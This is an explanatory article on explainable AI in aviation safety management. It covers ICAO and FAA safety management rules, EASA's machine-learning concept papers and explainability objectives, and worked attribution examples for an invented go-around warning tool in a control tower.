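# Explainable AI in Aviation Safety Risk Management and Safety Assurance

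## Safety management in aviation and what learned software changes

Explainable AI is a family of methods for explaining how an AI system produces its outputs. Airlines, airports, air traffic services and manufacturers must show that a system's risks are acceptable before they put it into use, and must keep checking for as long as they use it. For ordinary software, the established method is to compare the program, piece by piece, with written requirements. This method is hard to apply to machine learning because engineers fit a model to recorded data instead of writing out its behaviour. The model may do well in every test even though nobody can say which feature of a landing approach or an engine drove a given output. Explanations might supply some of this missing information. How much they can supply depends on what aviation organisations need to know, so this section begins with safety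 management.

### What a safety management system is

A safety management system (SMS) is the organised set of policies, processes and responsibilities by which an aviation organisation manages safety. It need not involve a computer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for common aviation standards, sets the minimum requirements in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention. As of October 2026, the version in force is that of Amendment 1, which has applied since November 2019. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) states that the new version applies from 26 November 2026. Both versions have the same basic structure of four components, which ICAO divides into twelve elements.

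The United States has its own rules in Part 5 of Title 14 of the federal regulations, with the current text in the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*. The first component, safety policy, must state the organisation's safety objectives and identify an accountable executive, who controls the money and staff and is ultimately responsible for safety performance. In safety risk management, the organisation identifies hazards, assesses their risks and chooses controls when it brings in a new system, revises an old one or writes a new procedure. In safety assurance, it uses monitoring and audits to check whether the controls work and whether it meets its objectives. Safety promotion covers training and communication. Assurance takes up most of an airline's daily effort, and the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), by a committee of US experts, calls it the most active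 component.

A hazard is a condition that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident. Safety risk is the predicted probability and severity of a hazard's consequences. A safety objective is a stated level of safety, or a limit on a harmful outcome, that a system or organisation must meet. ICAO's official definition requires only a statement of a desired safety outcome, but an objective without a measurable limit gives assurance staff little to check against.

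The American rules in Part 5 apply to airlines, commuter and charter operators, operators of certain other passenger flights for hire, and most companies that both design and build aircraft products, but not to air traffic services. Annex 19 does cover air traffic services, so a control tower has to run an SMS under the international standard. Part 5 is still useful to a tower because it describes the same steps in more detail.

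### One hazard, from report to review

In this example, arrivals and departures share each runway at an airport. In a go-around, a crew breaks off its approach and climbs away. Crews train for this manoeuvre, and it is normally safe. It becomes awkward for the tower when a controller has just released a departure from the same runway, because both aircraft then climb out along much the same track and the one behind may be faster. A tailwind makes go-arounds more likely because it tends to bring aircraft in high and fast. All the figures below are illustrative.

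ICAO requires hazard identification to combine reactive and proactive methods. In this tower, the reactive method is a review of two controller reports about aircraft that came too close after a go-around, and the proactive method is a search of four years of radar recordings. The search finds 400,000 approaches, 1,200 go-arounds, and eight cases in which the aircraft going around lost the required separation from a departure. The hazard behind these cases is that controllers release departures ahead of arrivals that are unlikely to land. The loss of separation is the consequence of that hazard.

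The tower's safety team has a likelihood of eight in 400,000 approaches, or one in 50,000, and must pair it with a severity. Neither Annex 19 nor Part 5 prescribes a scale. Part 5 requires each organisation to define a process for determining whether a risk is acceptable, and many organisations use a matrix of likelihood and severity classes. Both ratings must refer to the same outcome. Combining the severity of a collision with the likelihood of a lost separation would greatly overstate the risk, since very few lost separations end in a collision. Suppose the team rates lost separation as "major", finds one in 50,000 too frequent for that class, and decides it needs a control.

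Six of the eight cases happened with a tailwind above 5 knots, so the team proposes a rule that controllers hold departures whenever the tailwind exceeds 5 knots and an arrival is within 4 nautical miles. Part 5 requires the organisation to evaluate, before it introduces a control, whether the risk will be acceptable with that control in place. If the rule prevents all six tailwind cases, two remain in four years, or 0.5 per 100,000 approaches. The team accepts that rate and, as its safety performance indicator, tracks the number of separation losses after a go-around per 100,000 approaches, with a target below one.

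In the first year the tower handles 100,000 approaches and records two losses. That misses the target, but chance could explain it. If the true rate were 0.5 a year and the events were independent, the probability of two or more in a year would be 1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent. An indicator based on such rare events reacts slowly, so the team has to examine the individual cases. In both, the tailwind was only 4 knots, but the arriving aircraft was unusually fast and high. The rule did not cover these cases. Under Part 5, when a review identifies an ineffective control or a new hazard, the organisation must return to safety risk management. The team starts looking for a control that accounts for speed and height as well as wind, and a supplier offers one built on machine learning.

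### What passes between manufacturer and operator

A system safety assessment is an analysis of one product's design. The product's designer lists the ways in which each function could fail, classifies the effect of each failure from minor to catastrophic, and shows that the more severe effects are correspondingly improbable. An SMS, by contrast, governs how an organisation works and runs for as long as the organisation operates. The two are easy to confuse because manufacturers have SMSs too. Part 5 gives manufacturers already making products under their own or a licensed design until 28 May 2027 to implement an SMS.

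According to the National Academies, an operator's safety risk management largely extends the hazard analyses made when the regulator certified the aircraft and approved the operation, and those analyses show where assurance should collect data. The operator also receives the product's intended function, its operating limits, the designer's assumptions about crews, and any inspections on which the assessment relied. Under Part 5, an organisation that finds a hazard in its operating environment must notify any interfacing person who could address it, which may well be the manufacturer. A manufacturer under Part 5 must investigate the notices it receives. Under the amended Annex 19, organisations also look for hazards at their interfaces.

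In Europe, the safety assessment of air traffic systems is divided between providers. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes the division in its Concept Paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). A provider of air traffic services makes a safety assessment of each change to its system. Other providers, such as those supplying navigation or surveillance signals, make a safety support assessment, which shows that their service behaves as specified and will continue to do so. Newer EU rules also require certification or declaration of the equipment and approval of the organisations that design it. So the supplier of a tower tool can show that the tool meets its specification, but the air traffic service provider must judge whether the specified behaviour is safe at the airport where the tool is used.

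### How engineers trace software, and where the trace breaks

In a system safety assessment, failure probabilities work well for pumps and valves but poorly for software. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes, in a passage cited by the National Academies, that nobody can judge whether software is safe without knowing the context of its use. Software does not wear out. It keeps executing its instructions, and it causes harm when someone uses it outside the intended context or when the specification was wrong or incomplete. Engineers can control how carefully they turn a specification into a program. The safety assessment therefore assigns each item of software an assurance level, which determines how much evidence of that care its developers must produce.

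Most of the evidence consists of traces. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers refine system requirements into software requirements, then into more detailed requirements, and finally into code, recording the links at each step. Suppose the software must issue a caution when the tailwind exceeds 10 knots and the aircraft is below 500 feet. A reviewer can trace this requirement to the two comparisons in the code that implement it and to the tests that try values on either side of each limit. Every line of code can also be traced back to a requirement that justifies it. At the more demanding levels, engineers then measure which parts of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. If no test reached a part of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

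Now take a small neural network that reads four quantities and gives the probability of a go-around. The supplier encodes the runway as four on-off inputs, one for each landing direction, which with tailwind, speed and height makes seven inputs, x. Two layers of 32 units follow, and then a single output:

h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁), h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂), p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h₂ + b))

The weights W₁, W₂ and w and the offsets b₁, b₂ and b contain 256 + 1,056 + 33 = 1,345 numbers. Training starts them at random values and adjusts them step by step until p matches the outcomes of the recorded approaches as closely as possible. Much of the old method still works on this program. The code that multiplies and adds is short, and engineers can trace it to a requirement to evaluate these equations and test its results to the last digit. They cannot trace the 1,345 numbers this way. No requirement specifies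 any one of them, and no subset of them handles tailwind above 10 knots, because every unit in the first layer may use all seven inputs. Coverage measurement also loses most of its value. A single test approach runs nearly every line of the code, so full coverage provides almost no evidence of how the model behaves on the next approach.

Part of a learned tool's specification is in its data. The developers can still require that the tool warn of likely go-arounds, but only the recorded examples define what counts as "likely" on a given runway in a given wind. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, says that requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour and that this behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process. Its Concept Paper keeps the requirements-based approach at system level and adds learning assurance for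 the layers below. Learning assurance is the set of planned activities that show a model's data, training and verification are adequate. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA*, calls it the equivalent of development assurance for traditional software. It is newer and requires more evidence, because its users must show that the data are correct and representative, that the model generalises to approaches that were not in its training data, and that it stays robust in all foreseeable conditions.

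EASA's restrictions are a fair indication of how mature the method is. Issue 02 covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval. For supervised learning, in which each training example includes the correct answer, EASA will at first accept no learned components at the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft systems, or at the corresponding levels for air traffic systems. For unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, the highest level it will accept is lower still.

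### The operational design domain

If the data form part of the specification, someone has to record which conditions they should represent. The operational design domain (ODD) is the range and distribution of operating conditions for which developers design a learned model and claim its performance. EASA distinguishes it from the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system and is similar to, but more formal than, what aviation engineers have always recorded. The ODD refines that description to the level of detail a model needs. Developers use the ODD to select and prepare training data, and operators can later use it to check whether in-service data still fall within it.

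The definition of the ODD includes the distribution of parameter values as well as their range, because a combination of values can be rare in the data even when each value is within its limits. For the go-around model, the ODD might allow tailwinds up to 15 knots, approach speeds from 110 to 170 knots and all four landing directions (illustrative figures). An approach to the least-used runway with a 12-knot tailwind is within all these limits, but the records may contain hardly any like it. EASA similarly notes that in the operational domain, the permissible range of one parameter may depend on the value of another.

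An operational design domain (ODD) is hard to describe. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) attributes this to the step from the system down to the layers that contain machine learning, which engineers understand less well than the equivalent step in conventional development. Werner found that EASA specifies certain properties of an ODD but no format or method for defining one, and proposed a tabular language based on ISO 34503, a standard from automated driving. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, also proposes a tabular language, citing the same lack of guidance. For now, two suppliers could describe the same domain quite differently.

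### How much authority the AI has

EASA also classifies applications by how much decision-making people hand over to the machine. The scheme has four levels, and the Concept Paper splits each of the upper three into A and B. The tower examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Division of work | Example in a tower |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | The AI gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Labels old radar recordings for an archive |
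| 1: assistance (1A augmentation, 1B help with decisions) | The AI supports a person, who decides and acts | Warns that an approach may end in a go-around |
| 2: teaming (2A cooperation, 2B collaboration) | The AI may decide and act automatically, under a person who can override it at any time | Delays a departure unless the controller intervenes |
| 3: advanced automation (3A safeguarded by a person, 3B unsupervised) | The AI decides and acts with limited or no human intervention | Sequences all traffic while a person monitors remotely |

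Issue 02 gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. A notice from EASA (2026) announced a proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning. Comments closed on 12 August 2026. These levels are separate from the assurance level, because a Level 1 tool only informs, but if a controller relies on it at the wrong moment, the consequences may be as bad as those of an automatic action.

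### The go-around warning tool

The running example is the supplier's offer to the tower, an invented product. It is intended to warn a tower controller that an approach may end in a go-around, early enough for the controller to decide about departures. When an arriving aircraft is 4 nautical miles from the runway, the model uses the tailwind, the aircraft's speed, its height and the runway identifier to compute the probability of a go-around. If the probability is 0.30 or more, a warning appears beside the aircraft's label on the controller's display. At 140 knots, the aircraft is then a little over 100 seconds from the runway. The supplier trained the model on 300,000 recorded approaches, of which 900 ended in a go-around. These figures are also illustrative. The direct users are the tower controllers; pilots do not see the warning, but it affects them. The tool is at Level 1 because the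 controller makes every decision and takes every action. It is probably at 1A, whereas a version that recommended holding the departure would look more like 1B.

The tool can err in two ways. It may miss a go-around, so that the controller, seeing no warning, releases a departure, the arriving crew breaks off its approach, and the two aircraft lose separation. The tool was meant to control this hazard, but may make it worse if controllers have come to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance. The tool may also warn of a go-around that would never have happened. If a departing aircraft has already lined up on the runway and the controller withholds its take-off clearance because of the warning, the arriving crew has to go around because the runway is still occupied. The false warning has then caused an unnecessary go-around at low height. The prediction also looks correct in the record,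 which will mislead anyone who later judges the tool by counting outcomes.

The tower would learn little about either error from an overall accuracy figure. A useless tool that never gave a warning would still be right on 299,100 of the 300,000 approaches, or 99.7 per cent. To put this tool through its risk process, the tower has to know the model's assumptions, what data it depends on and how uncertain its predictions are.

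Safety risk management begins with a system analysis, which should include the assumptions behind the software. The supplier may have assumed that the wind reading is current, that every aircraft flies a standard descent path, or that controllers will respond to a warning in a certain way. Some assumptions will be documented, but others may have been learned unintentionally in training and exist only in the model's weights.

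Dependence on data matters both before and after the tool enters service. If most of the tailwind approaches in the records went to one runway, the model may have learned to predict risk from the runway identifier and made little use of the wind. It could still score very well on the old records. The problem would appear when the tower closed that runway for repairs and sent the same traffic to another. Part 5 requires organisations to monitor their operating environment for changes, but the people monitoring it have to know which changes affect this model.

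The risk assessment needs a likelihood, and the tool's confidence score looks like one. When the tool shows 0.30, the safety team has to establish whether about 30 in 100 such approaches end in a go-around, and whether that still holds for a 12-knot tailwind on the runway with the fewest records.

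## Kinds of explanation and what regulators ask for

A request to "explain the go-around tool" is too vague for the supplier to act on. A controller who sees a warning needs to find out within seconds what is unusual about that aircraft, while the tower's safety team can spend weeks finding out whether the model relies on the wind or on the runway identifier. EASA allows for such differences in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, which defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in appropriate detail and at an appropriate time, about how an AI application produces its results. An explanation is that information, so the same printout can explain the tool to a data scientist but not to a controller. Before choosing a method, the supplier therefore has to know who will use the explanation, what it should explain and what decision it should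 support.

### Who needs an explanation, and of what

EASA distinguishes four groups of people who need explanations. Three of them (developers, approval authorities and people who analyse past operations) want a detailed view of the system's inner workings, so EASA groups their needs under development and post-operations explainability. The fourth group, people who use the system in their daily work, needs operational explainability. The tower examples below are invented.

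| Group | In the tower example | A question they might ask | Kind of explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The supplier's data scientists | Does the model respond to wind on every runway? | Development and post-operations |
| Approval authorities | The national authority that oversees the tower | What supports the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour? | Development and post-operations |
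| Operational users | Tower controllers | Why is there a warning for this aircraft? | Operational |
| Analysts of past operations | Safety investigators | Why was there no warning before last week's go-around? | Development and post-operations |

Other papers that draw on EASA divide the groups differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), which concerns decision support for en-route control, distinguishes three kinds of explainability, including a separate post-operations kind for governance and maintenance. That division suits a safety management system rather well, because the supplier's developers have the model and its training data, while the tower's safety staff may have only the records of what the tool displayed.

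Explanations can also be item-level, describing how a model behaves in general, or output-level, giving the reasons for one output. The supplier would have an item-level explanation if it added 5 knots of tailwind to every recorded approach, left the other inputs alone, and found that the predicted probability tripled on average. It would have an output-level explanation if a warning appeared for one aircraft with a predicted probability of 0.33, and it found that the model would have given 0.04 with no tailwind. (These figures, like all those for the tool in this section, are illustrative.) The tower may well need both kinds. If one runway takes 2 per cent of arrivals and the model ignores the wind there, the overall average will barely change, and the fault will stay hidden until someone looks at that runway separately.

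EASA expects item-level explanations to serve mainly development and post-operations staff. It considers output-level explanations potentially useful to everyone because they can be simpler. EASA equates item-level with "a priori" and output-level with "post hoc", but researchers usually call any explanation obtained by analysing a finished model post hoc. By that definition, the tripling in the example, which is an item-level explanation, is also post hoc.

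### Transparency, traceability and interpretable models

Transparency means that people can obtain information about a system. The supplier could be completely transparent by giving the tower all 1,345 numbers in the network, the code and the training data, but this would not help controllers understand a warning. In its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA treats transparency and explainability as a single theme, which covers the information people need about a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. Much of this information is ordinary documentation. For example, the tower needs to know if the supplier did not design the tool for helicopters, but a statement of this in the manual doesn't explain how the model arrives at a probability.

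Traceability is a record of where something came from. The supplier could trace the warning at 0.33 to the model version, the training data and the readings of wind, speed and height, and still not know why those readings gave 0.33 and not 0.10. Certification engineers use the word more narrowly for the links between requirements and code, which do not extend to a network's weights. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes this gap partly to DO-178C's assumption of determinism, that the same input always gives the same output, which it says a trained network does not satisfy. A frozen model like the tower's does satisfy it, since the same readings will give 0.33 every time. The paper is more convincing when it quotes an earlier study by EASA and the company Daedalean, which found that the link between requirements and implementation is statistical. The tower can require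 the tool to catch 80 per cent of go-arounds, but nobody can derive from that requirement what the tool should display for one given aircraft, and an explanation of the tool's output does not supply the missing requirement.

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow its calculation directly. Suppose the supplier replaced the network with this formula:

z = −6.5 + 0.3t + 0.09(s − 140) + 0.005h + r, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

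Here t is the tailwind in knots, s the speed in knots, h the height in feet above the standard descent path, and r an adjustment for the runway. With t = 8, s = 160, h = 320 and r = 0, the tailwind adds 2.4 to z, the speed 1.8 and the height 1.6. So z is −0.7 and p is about 0.33. Without the tailwind, z would be −3.1 and p about 0.04. Anyone can check this explanation by repeating the sum. An engineer usually needs a second calculation to explain the network, and then has to ask about its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the network computes.

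A knot of tailwind always adds 0.3 to z, so the formula cannot represent a runway where tailwind matters more unless the developers add a term for it. The formula can also be wrong even though it is readable. If r were very large for one runway and the weight on t close to zero, the safety team would see that the model relied on the runway, but would still have to find out why.

### What EASA asks of applicants

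Issue 02 has nine objectives for development and post-operations explainability, of which EXP-01 to EXP-03 deal with explanation in the usual sense. Under EXP-01, the applicant (the organisation seeking approval) lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and assumed expertise. A separate objective covers end users. Under EXP-02, the applicant describes what each group needs, and under EXP-03 it identifies and documents the methods that meet those needs, at item level, output level or both.

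For the tower tool, the EXP-01 list might include an inspector from the national authority who knows aviation safety well but has never trained a neural network. Under EXP-02, the supplier might record that the inspector needs to see whether the model responds to wind the same way on every runway. Under EXP-03, the supplier might document a curve for each runway that plots probability against tailwind. A supplier who starts with the method can easily produce charts that no one on the list can use.

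EASA's examples of explanation methods, which it calls illustrative, come from image recognition. They include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected an output, and local approximation, in which an engineer fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. Local approximation would suit a model that takes four readings as input, but a map of highlighted pixels has no direct use for such a model.

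The needs recorded under EXP-02 should support at least three goals. One is to strengthen the input-output link, which means showing how the inputs lead to the output. EASA also refers to establishing causal relationships between the two. The supplier can do this by experiment because it controls the inputs. For example, it can raise the tailwind from 0 to 15 knots, hold every other input fixed and record the model's output, p. This shows how tailwind affects p, but it does not show that tailwind causes go-arounds, since the tailwind days in the records may also have been gusty.

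Detecting residual bias means looking for systematic error that remains after the developers have checked the data. The supplier could change only the runway identifier of each recorded approach. If the probability for one approach then falls from 0.33 to 0.05, the identifier accounts for the whole difference. Someone who knows the airport then has to decide whether a real feature, such as a late turn towards one runway, justifies the difference. EASA wants this goal to cover the trained model, the inference model or both. The inference model is the version that engineers convert to run on the operational equipment, and the conversion can alter the outputs slightly.

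Showing the absence of unintended behaviour is much harder, because the claim covers every input in the operational design domain. Explanations of 200 approaches may reveal an unintended behaviour, but they cannot show that there are none. For the go-around tool, the supplier can more easily test every combination of tailwinds from 0 to 15 knots and speeds from 110 to 170 knots in 1-knot steps, heights over a 1,000-foot range in 25-foot steps, and four landing directions. A laptop can evaluate all 16 × 61 × 41 × 4 = 160,064 combinations in seconds. The supplier needs no explanation method for this, only a written statement of which outputs it would regard as wrong. A system that uses camera images has far too many possible inputs for such a search. Explanations are most tempting as evidence for such systems, even though they cover the smallest fraction of possible cases there.

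The three objectives do not state how closely an explanation must match the model to be acceptable, or what the applicant should do when an explanation casts doubt on a good test result. EASA describes explanation methods as a key area of current research and expects to add objectives as better techniques emerge. It also expects applicants to revisit the methods when a system changes. A move to a second airport might count as a change of installation. For that kind of change, EASA expects the stakeholders and their needs to stay the same, but EXP-03 applies again.

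The other six objectives, EXP-04 to EXP-09, concern confidence indications, the monitoring of inputs and outputs, and data recording. Few researchers would call these explanations. A log of wind readings doesn't explain anything by itself, but an investigator would probably need it to explain a missed go-around. The category may also be growing. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from the agency, shows EASA moving part of an ethics objective, on interaction with AI, into explainability. When a supplier claims to meet EASA's explainability objectives, the tower should ask which ones, because a supplier could meet six of the nine without giving a reason for any output.

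Under Issue 02, controllers might receive no explanation at all. EASA expects development and post-operations explainability to be necessary at every AI level, in a depth that depends mainly on how critical the system is. It asks for specific operational explanations only from Level 1B upwards. At Level 1A, where the go-around tool probably belongs, it considers the existing human factors requirements and guidance sufficient. These are substantial for large aeroplanes, because EASA's certification specifications include design principles for flight decks. For air traffic control, EASA notes that the EU regulation has no human factors requirements for equipment design, and it refers applicants to assessment methods from European research programmes. The explanation controllers receive may therefore depend largely on whether the tower's tool counts as 1A or 1B.

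### Does explanation depend on learning assurance?

EASA regards learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, which it calls "impractical" without confidence in a model's performance and intended behaviour. Taken literally, this is wrong. The supplier can plot probability against tailwind for a model whose training data nobody has checked, and should, since the plot may reveal that the data are bad. EASA's reasons for wanting explainability include finding a model's errors, undesirable bias and boundaries, and helping developers fix it. Developers need this most before they have confidence in the model. EASA adds that explanation methods will support the objectives of learning assurance, so in practice the two have to be done together.

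The view is easier to defend if it concerns explanations as evidence. Suppose the software that labelled the training data recorded every practice low approach as a go-around, and that pilots tend to fly these approaches fast. The model would learn that high speed predicts a go-around. An accurate explanation of the model's warning would name high speed as the reason, which a controller would find plausible even though it is misleading about the aircraft. A check of the labels would find the error, but the explanation alone would not. Unintended behaviour raises a similar difficulty, because recognising it requires a description of the intended behaviour, and writing that description is part of the assurance work.

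*Explainable AI* (2026) gives explanation a larger role. It describes certification on performance alone as "trust by performance" and objects that this leaves the limits of validity, the failure modes, the biases and the question of liability poorly understood. It proposes "trust by understanding" as a possible framework, in which certifiers use performance and explanation together. EASA would not dispute that both are useful, but the two positions differ on a model that performs well and that nobody can explain. Such a model should presumably fail under "trust by understanding". EASA could still accept it, because its framework includes a separate block, safety risk mitigation, for cases in which the applicant cannot open the "black box" far enough and must control the remaining risk by other means. For example, the tower might hold departures in any strong tailwind, whatever the tool displays.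 EASA's position seems more reasonable for a Level 1 tool with a workable fallback, but it is harder to accept where no independent control exists.

### From concept paper to European law

EASA published Issue 02 to give applicants an early view of its expectations. The document is not law, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. Parts of it can still bind a particular applicant through special conditions, which are requirements that EASA writes for one product when the general specifications do not cover a novel feature. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its first concept papers to certification projects in this way.

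Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that these requirements will reach aviation through its own rules. The Act's requirements on explanation are fairly modest. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisation deploying it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The Act does not specify a method or distinguish item-level from output-level explanation.

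EASA's first legislative step was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a new set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to that part of the Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency's aim of preparing for future requirements on AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming, which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. The terms of reference for the rulemaking, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. The main change is in legal form, as EASA is turning objectives that it could apply project by project into a general framework with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the framework's elements, along with technical robustness, safety risk mitigation and human oversight. If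 EASA adopts the framework in this form, applicants will have to address explanation as a matter of general policy.

The NPA alone would not oblige the tower's supplier to explain anything, because the framework still has to be connected to the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA plans to do this in a second NPA, and the terms of reference list the regulations it intends to amend, including those for air traffic services and their ground equipment. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (Avionics and Testing Innovations) gave 2026 as the planned year for the second NPA. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving toward domain-specific requirements. The paper that EASA presented to Asian and Pacific authorities that month lists only the first NPA among the agency's recent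 work.

Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, published on 3 June 2026, is a separate document and, like Issue 02, non-binding. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, reports that it keeps the division between operational and development explainability. According to the post, EASA now describes the operational domain and the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. The applicant shows that an output arose within the declared conditions instead of tracing it to a requirement. This helps set limits but does not explain the output. For example, an approach with a 12-knot tailwind lies within the tower's ODD whether or not the model uses the wind.

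The post also reports that EASA acknowledges that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system, and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. This seems more realistic than asking applicants to show that a system has no unintended behaviour. Two other changes could affect how much explanation applicants provide. At Level 3B no person is involved during the operation, so explanations would mainly be for developers and investigators. EASA also proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step, within limits, for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. If the depth of development explainability still depends on criticality, such a system might also need less explanation.

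### The FAA and the industry standard

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. This plan for developing assurance methods relies on existing aviation processes and industry standards, and distinguishes systems whose training ends before they enter service from systems that continue to learn in use. It is not a rule, so it does not oblige applicants to provide explanations. EASA has gone further by at least specifying, in Issue 02, whose needs an applicant should record and what goals the explanations should serve.

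A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is writing the standard that both regulators are following. The standard, to be designated ARP6983 and ED-324, will cover the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EASA expects work of this kind to help complete its means of compliance. In a presentation for an FAA exchange meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The same month, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026. Until the committee publishes a final text, the standard requires no explanations, and how the final version will treat them remains open.

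## Finding hidden assumptions and data dependencies

Neither EASA nor the FAA prescribes an explanation method, so the supplier of the go-around tool has to choose one that suits what the tower wants to find. Before the tool enters service, the tower mostly wants to find its assumptions. An assumption is a condition that must hold for an output to be valid. The supplier will have written some of these down, for example that the wind reading is no more than two minutes old. Training can add others without anyone noticing, such as an assumption that the airport will go on allocating its runways as it did in the records. (All figures for the tower and its tool are again illustrative.)

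### What a model can depend on

A model depends on an input if changing that input changes the output. It also depends on its training data, because training on different records would have produced different weights. In service, it depends on the sources of its inputs, since a wind sensor or radar feed can fail while the model stays the same.

*Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that predicts go-arounds at New York's John F. Kennedy airport during the last 10 nautical miles of the approach. The network was built from records of 585,680 arrivals, of which 2,302 ended in a go-around. Its inputs include the tailwind and the landing runway. The records show which runway each aircraft used, but a live system does not receive the runway assignment directly, so a program infers it from the flight path. The program was right for about 90 per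 cent of flights at 10 nautical miles and for nearly all of them below 8 nautical miles. Another input, the runway occupancy buffer, is itself a prediction of how closely one aircraft will follow another onto the runway. If the explanation for a high go-around probability is a short buffer, the controller still doesn't know whether the buffer was predicted correctly.

### Dividing the credit among inputs

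Feature attribution is a method that divides credit for a model's output among its inputs. A common version, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule from the theory of cooperative games for sharing a payoff among players. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n inputs, and S is any subset that excludes i. The function v(S) is the predicted probability when only the inputs in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in the prediction when i also becomes known. The fraction weights these changes so that every order in which the inputs could become known counts equally.

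Take an approach to runway 27 with a 10-knot tailwind. To keep the sum short, the supplier fixes speed and height at their recorded values and treats the four on-off runway inputs as one input, the runway identifier. The predicted risk is 0.05 with neither the tailwind nor the runway known, 0.15 with only the tailwind, 0.20 with only the runway, and 0.25 with both. Two inputs can become known in two orders, each with a weight of ½:

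Tailwind: ½ × (0.15 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.25 − 0.20) = 0.075

Runway identifier: ½ × (0.20 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.25 − 0.15) = 0.125

The credits add up to 0.20, the rise from 0.05 to 0.25. The runway identifier receives 62.5 per cent of the credit, which should surprise anyone who expected the wind to matter most.

The two inputs raise the risk by 0.10 and 0.15 separately, but by only 0.20 together. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures such overlaps with the Shapley interaction. For two inputs this is v(both) − v(tailwind) − v(runway) + v(neither), which gives −0.05 in the example. A negative interaction suggests that the inputs partly carry the same information. The model may therefore be using the runway as a proxy for the wind because the two were correlated in the training data. If so, the prediction assumes that this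 correlation will continue, and the assumption fails if the airport changes how it allocates its runways.

The credits alone cannot confirm this, partly because "known" has more than one meaning. *A Decision Support System for Safer Airplane Landings* (2021), which applies SHAP to predictions of runway conditions, defines the values through a conditional expectation. On that definition, v(runway) is the average prediction over approaches to that runway, in whatever winds usually occur there. Suppose a different model ignored the runway and predicted 0.25 in a strong tailwind and 0 otherwise. If 20 per cent of all approaches had a strong tailwind, but 80 per cent of approaches to runway 27 did, v would be 0.05 with nothing known, 0.20 with the runway known, and 0.25 with the tailwind or both known. The runway identifier would get a credit of 0.075 even though the model never uses it.

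Li and colleagues instead replace each unknown input with a fixed baseline value. With a baseline of zero tailwind, the runway identifier would rightly get no credit in this second model. But the result then depends on the baseline. Blank pixels would have resembled the dark shadows in their radar images, so they filled the hidden areas with random noise. Zero tailwind has a similar drawback because it describes an ordinary calm day, not missing information. When a supplier reports credits, the tower also needs the supplier's definition of "known".

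### What other methods find and miss

In occlusion, an engineer hides one input, usually by replacing it with a neutral value, and records how much the output changes. For the approach to runway 27, hiding the tailwind lowers the risk estimate from 0.25 to 0.20, and hiding the runway lowers it to 0.15. Occlusion is quick, but it can miss a dependence on an input when another input carries the same information. If the tailwind or the runway alone were enough to produce a risk estimate of 0.25, hiding either one would change nothing and both would look unimportant. Shapley values would credit each with 0.10.

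Ding and colleagues used a method related to occlusion, in which they shuffled the values of one input among the flights and measured how much worse the predictions became. The most important inputs were the time that the aircraft ahead had spent on the runway, the number of objects on the runway, and the arriving aircraft's energy. Ground speed had little importance, and at some distances its importance was negative, which the researchers thought might indicate overfitting or noise. Ground speed may also have scored low because kinetic energy depends on speed, so the model could still get much of the speed information from the energy input. The researchers ranked only inputs that change during an approach, so the ranking could not have revealed even a strong dependence on the runway identifier, which does not change.

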